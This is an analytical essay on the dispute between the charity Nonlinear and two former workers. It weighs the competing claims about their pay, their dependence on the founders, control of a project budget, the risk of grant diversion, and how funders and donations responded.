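Alice and Chloe left Nonlinear in mid-2022 and began telling people in the EA movement about their time there. According to *Effective Aspersions*, an essay from December 2023, they also complained to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, but asked it not to tell Nonlinear. As the rumours spread, CEA stopped inviting Nonlinear to present at conferences.

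The complaints became public in November 2022, in the comments under Nonlinear's offer of emergency grants. An anonymous commenter wrote that Nonlinear had mistreated employees and interns and had sometimes not paid them what it promised. The commenter admitted this was secondhand gossip and thought people might still consider applying. Woods denied the claims about pay and offered to show bank records and recorded interviews to CEA.

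In September 2023 Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, which he based mostly on a search for negative information. He then paid Alice and Chloe $5,000 each of his own money. Nonlinear replied on 12 December with a long post and an appendix of about 200 pages. It argued that someone who had committed $10,000 to his sources before seeing the other side's evidence would find it hard to change his mind.

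Brennan read all of it and found factual errors by Pace and many places where Woods had misquoted or misdescribed what Pace and Chloe wrote. Brennan also thought the two sides agreed on most of what had happened and disagreed mainly about whether it was bad.

*Effective Aspersions*, by an outsider to the movement, criticises Pace much more harshly. It points out that only five people were present for most of the disputed events, and that Pace put his list of allegations to three of them less than a week before publication. He refused to wait another week for their evidence, even when they threatened to sue. This criticism is serious where the dispute is about who said what in a private house, but it matters less for the money, because Nonlinear has since published figures that other people can check.

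### What was Chloe's pay worth?

Both sides agree that Chloe received $1,000 a month plus her living costs, but they disagree about how clear this arrangement was beforehand and how much it was worth.

Pace wrote that Chloe had a verbal agreement for a package worth about $75,000 a year, which Woods later corrected to $70,000. Nonlinear says it has a written contract and recordings of the interviews in which it explained the terms. Woods wrote in a forum comment that messages Chloe sent before she joined show that she understood the package. Another user pointed out that, by Nonlinear's own account, it sent the contract six days after Chloe started. But the interviews and messages came earlier, so Chloe probably knew what form her pay would take.

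Nonlinear's estimate of $70,000 consists of the $12,000 stipend and about $58,000 in living costs. Nonlinear also says there was never a plan to make the package "add up" to that sum, so Chloe had no guarantee of it. Brennan found that Nonlinear was on course to spend $70,000 to $75,000 a year on Chloe, as it was on Alice, but a quarter of it went on flights, a car, a laptop and a phone. Most employers wouldn't count these as pay if the job required them, although Chloe kept the laptop. Without that quarter, the package was worth about $52,500 to $56,000.

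Even this figure probably overstates the value to Chloe. Brennan points out that someone given a $10,000 share of a villa can only live in it, and can't save it or give it away as they could with cash. It could also be unclear what counted as pay. Chloe wrote that Spartz bought her a laptop as a "productivity tool" and later told her that it had raised her January salary.

When Chloe resigned, she suggested that Nonlinear could solve the problem by paying her the $75,000 as an ordinary salary. Woods thought she wanted the $75,000 in addition to having her living costs paid, which would have roughly doubled Nonlinear's spending on her. Chloe says she meant the salary to replace those payments.

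Nonlinear also says it consistently paid Alice on time, but according to Brennan, its own screenshots show that her stipend for April 2022 reached her account in mid-June and her May stipend in July. Nonlinear had sent the April payment on time, but it seems to have got stuck in verification. Woods said the May payment was late because Alice "wanted space".

Alice also received about €2,900 shortly after she left. Pace described the money as unpaid salary, while Nonlinear said it was reimbursement for expenses she had been slow to submit.

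### Did the workers depend on Spartz?

Pace was 85% confident that Alice and Chloe were more financially, socially and legally dependent on their bosses than employees at any other organisation he knew of in the field. He reported that Alice had €700 in her bank account when she quit and had sometimes phoned Spartz to ask for an immediate transfer.

Nonlinear replied that Alice had another account and a business that she said earned her about $3,000 a month. It also said that she asked for a raise after three months and, when allowed to choose her own pay, chose $72,000 a year, or $6,000 a month. Pace reported that Alice received about $8,000 in all, including a single payment of about $6,000 after she left. If that payment was one month's pay at the new rate, both figures are right, and Alice hardly had time to benefit from the raise.

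According to Pace, the $6,000 came out of the budget for Alice's project, so an outside funder paid it. Her earlier stipends of $1,000 a month came from Spartz. Woods had thought of Alice as an employee since the end of February 2022, but Spartz thought she was travelling and collaborating with them because she wanted to, and he saw the stipends as a generous gift.

A misunderstanding like this is less likely when a charity pays the wages, because it has to put workers on the payroll or sign contracts with them. Nonlinear explained that it had not yet incorporated, and that setting up the legal entity was one of Chloe's first tasks. Brennan objected that the two workers could have been employed by either Spartz Philanthropies, which still existed, though without its tax exemption, or Rethink Charity. Spartz Philanthropies is the better suggestion, because a "Model C" sponsor like Rethink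 Charity doesn't usually employ a project's staff.

Brennan, who isn't a lawyer, also thought the pay arrangement probably broke tax and minimum-wage laws. Nonlinear says that, to the best of its knowledge, it did all the legally required accounting. It says it will no longer use that form of pay or live with employees.

### Who controlled the project's budget?

Alice's project had money from FTX, but the two sides disagree about how much. Pace wrote that it had $100,000. The founders told him it had $250,000, and in its December reply Nonlinear gave a figure of about $240,000 for what it called the Productivity Fund.

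Pace later told Brennan that FTX had given Nonlinear four grants of $100,000 to divide among the charities it incubated, and that Alice had expected one of the grants. Woods wrote in a forum comment that she didn't know where the $100,000 came from. So the two sides may be talking about different money.

The larger figure is close to the Future Fund's total support for Nonlinear, which was still listed as $250,000 on the EA Forum's wiki in December 2023. If this is the same money, nearly all of the Future Fund's support was for a single project. That would explain why Drew Spartz said Nonlinear couldn't use it for emergency grants. The wiki doesn't list another $400,000 from FTX. Either its list is incomplete, or Pace or Alice misunderstood what FTX had promised.

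Nonlinear says that Alice only managed an in-house project. It has meeting minutes that describe her as the project's manager, and it says it reimbursed her expenses, never sent her a grant agreement and told her not to open a separate bank account. It accuses her of secretly opening one and trying to transfer the $240,000 out of its control, though it doesn't think she had bad intentions. Brennan knew of no public statement from Alice when Brennan's review came out.

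Clara Collier explained, in a comment that Brennan quotes, why most of this evidence also fits Alice's version. Her magazine, Asterisk, has a fiscal sponsor that holds its money and does its accounts, and she reports to the sponsor's chief executive. She still has full control of the magazine, and it will take the money raised for it when it becomes independent.

The founders had also given Alice some reason to think the project would be hers. According to Pace's summary of his interview with them, the founders said they had discussed giving her "95% control" and that she left because she wanted full control. Spartz replied "Good summary!", although Nonlinear complains that Pace left out the rest of the message, which said that some points still needed clarification. Nonlinear wrote in its reply that the project might have become a separate organisation in about half a year. Brennan didn't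 decide who was right, but thought Alice could reasonably have believed she was founding her own organisation.

Alice told Pace she quit after learning that the money would stay in "the Nonlinear bank account" and that she would have to ask for it. Since Nonlinear had not incorporated, the account must have been in the name of another organisation or a person, but it isn't clear which. A short written agreement about who would keep the money if Alice left could have prevented much of this argument.

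### Would a grant reach the right project?

Pace's most damaging claim, from a potential donor's point of view, was that Nonlinear might spend money given for a project on something else. He called this "quite plausible (>20%)" and advised anyone who had already funded a project there to ask for receipts.

Pace gave no example of a misspent grant. He said he hadn't had time to write much on the subject and was passing on impressions from his interviews. The 20% is therefore a guess about the founders' character, based largely on what he had heard about their attitude to rules and paperwork.

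Nonlinear didn't address the guess in its answer. According to Brennan, Woods took a sentence from the same passage, about how reluctant the founders would be to fill in paperwork, treated it as a complaint by Chloe, and replied that the paperwork had been Chloe's job. Brennan called this "completely unresponsive" because the sentence was Pace's own opinion. Apart from stating that it did what the law required, Nonlinear says little else about accounting in the main text of its report. The appendix has detailed records of spending on Alice and Chloe, but a funder would want equally detailed records for its own grant.

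Some evidence supports Nonlinear's side. In WhatsApp messages that Nonlinear published, Woods told Alice that she could spend the project's budget as she saw fit, but only on things the original application covered. Woods wrote this privately, before any public dispute, and it's what a donor would hope to find. Drew's refusal to use Future Fund money for the emergency grants also supports Nonlinear's side.

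The risk Pace described also does not apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant, which made up more than two thirds of the known outside money. That grant was for general support, so Nonlinear could spend it on any of its projects without breaking a promise.

Nonlinear Inc.'s tax return for 2024, which Siviq republishes, is only slightly reassuring. The charity reported that it keeps records of its grants and that it knew of no significant diversion of its assets. It also reported that it had no policy on how long to keep documents. Neither an auditor nor an independent director had checked its answers.

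### Does a rich founder escape scrutiny?

In December 2022, the forum user Richard TK complained that rich founders never have to earn anyone's trust. Most new charities have to persuade a funder before they can hire anyone. The funder can ask for references and a budget, and can refuse to give more if it doesn't like the results. A founder who pays the bills can skip all of this and carry on after other people have lost confidence. Richard TK proposed that the EA movement do background checks on wealthy newcomers, as companies do on new employees.

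Nonlinear went through some of this scrutiny. SFF, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund all supported it, and Alice and Chloe were still working there during SFF's round. If outside funders reliably found this kind of trouble, at least one of the three should have noticed it.

The funders may not have looked very hard. A recommender in an SFF round that gave out $9.6 million described four hours-long meetings and many more hours of reading and research, but still felt that so much money deserved far more time. Funders also have little reason to ask who pays an assistant's rent when they are assessing a charity's plans for AI safety.

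The outside grants therefore don't refute Richard TK's argument. By Pace's account, Spartz himself paid for the arrangements that caused most of the trouble. A house he rented with his own money wouldn't have been in the budget that Rethink Charity monitored.

During the dispute, one forum user asked why being shut out of the EA movement would matter to Nonlinear if Spartz was wealthy and provided most of its funding. Another user replied that an organisation that connects founders with ideas, funding and mentors can't do much if nobody wants to work with it.

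### What funders did

The best-documented response came before Pace's post. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the movement, gave about $73,000 to a three-person hiring agency that Nonlinear was incubating, probably High Impact Recruiting, which was the same size. The fund's website listed the grant under Nonlinear's name, which alarmed a forum user after Pace's post. A fund manager explained that the money had gone to a separate company and never passed through Nonlinear.

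CEA's community health team, which handles complaints about people in the movement, had known about the application and some of the complaints. A member of the team later said she hadn't advised the fund to reject the application because the three people running the agency weren't Nonlinear staff, she had no concerns about them, and they wouldn't be living with Woods and Spartz. She said she had also promised confidentiality, so she couldn't investigate further or tell the fund anything that might identify who had complained.

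She did recommend one condition, that the agency and Nonlinear sign a contract setting out their roles. This was to keep them from disagreeing about who owned the project or its money, as Alice and Nonlinear had. The fund manager said the fund would almost certainly not have asked for a contract without that earlier disagreement.

This seems a sensible compromise. As an outside funder, the fund could withhold $73,000 until it got clearer terms from Spartz, while Alice and Chloe could only ask him for them.

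After Pace's post, much of the advice to funders was negative. Pace said he wouldn't work with Nonlinear and recommended that professional communities exclude it. Brennan didn't want the founders expelled from the movement, but thought grants to Nonlinear for mentoring or incubation were likely to backfire. Brennan also warned that a grant for something harmless, such as the podcast, might subsidise the incubator by freeing up money Nonlinear would otherwise have spent on the podcast.

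Opinion shifted somewhat after Nonlinear's reply. One commenter on the reply thought Woods had mostly shown that the most serious claims were probably false, but would still stop funding Nonlinear because of how she had responded. Another, in the discussion of Brennan's review, wanted Nonlinear to admit its mistakes and remain part of the movement under closer scrutiny. Neither said whether they had ever given Nonlinear money.

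SFF appears not to have commented publicly on the dispute. It has listed only one grant to Nonlinear, made more than a year before Pace's post, so the gap since then began too early for the post to have caused it. The Future Fund had already closed before the post appeared.

Some private donors stayed when the first complaints appeared. About 30 joined the emergency effort after November 2022, and about as many funders had signed up for the Nonlinear Network when it launched in spring 2023. There is no similar count from after September 2023, when far more people had heard the allegations.

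### The fall in contributions

Contributions to Nonlinear Inc. fell by 95% from 2023 to 2024. Pace's post came out in the last four months of 2023, so the timing is consistent with the dispute having driven donors away.

However, almost three quarters of the 2023 money came from Rethink Charity, which was probably passing on grants that Nonlinear had won earlier. Once that money had arrived, contributions would have dropped sharply even if every other donor had stayed. Without Rethink Charity's payments, contributions fell by 82% from 2023 to 2024. They had already halved from 2022 to 2023 by the same measure, though the charities' accounting years may not match exactly. Some of the earlier money may also have been for the emergency grants, which donors had no reason to repeat.

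In its tax return, which Siviq republishes, Nonlinear Inc. said it needed less outside money because it had moved towards its own projects. This is believable, since it had more than $900,000 in reserve at the start of the year. But the dispute could have been a reason for the move. If other founders were avoiding Nonlinear, it would have had fewer outside projects to raise money for. It also had little to gain from telling the tax authority if its donors had lost faith in it.

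Nonlinear says the complaints seriously damaged its reputation and that event organisers withdrew invitations. In its December reply, it doesn't name a donor who left or a grant it lost. A list of the funders it approached after September 2023, with their answers, would be much better evidence than the yearly totals, because a charity that stops asking for money can report the same income as one whose donors all refuse.
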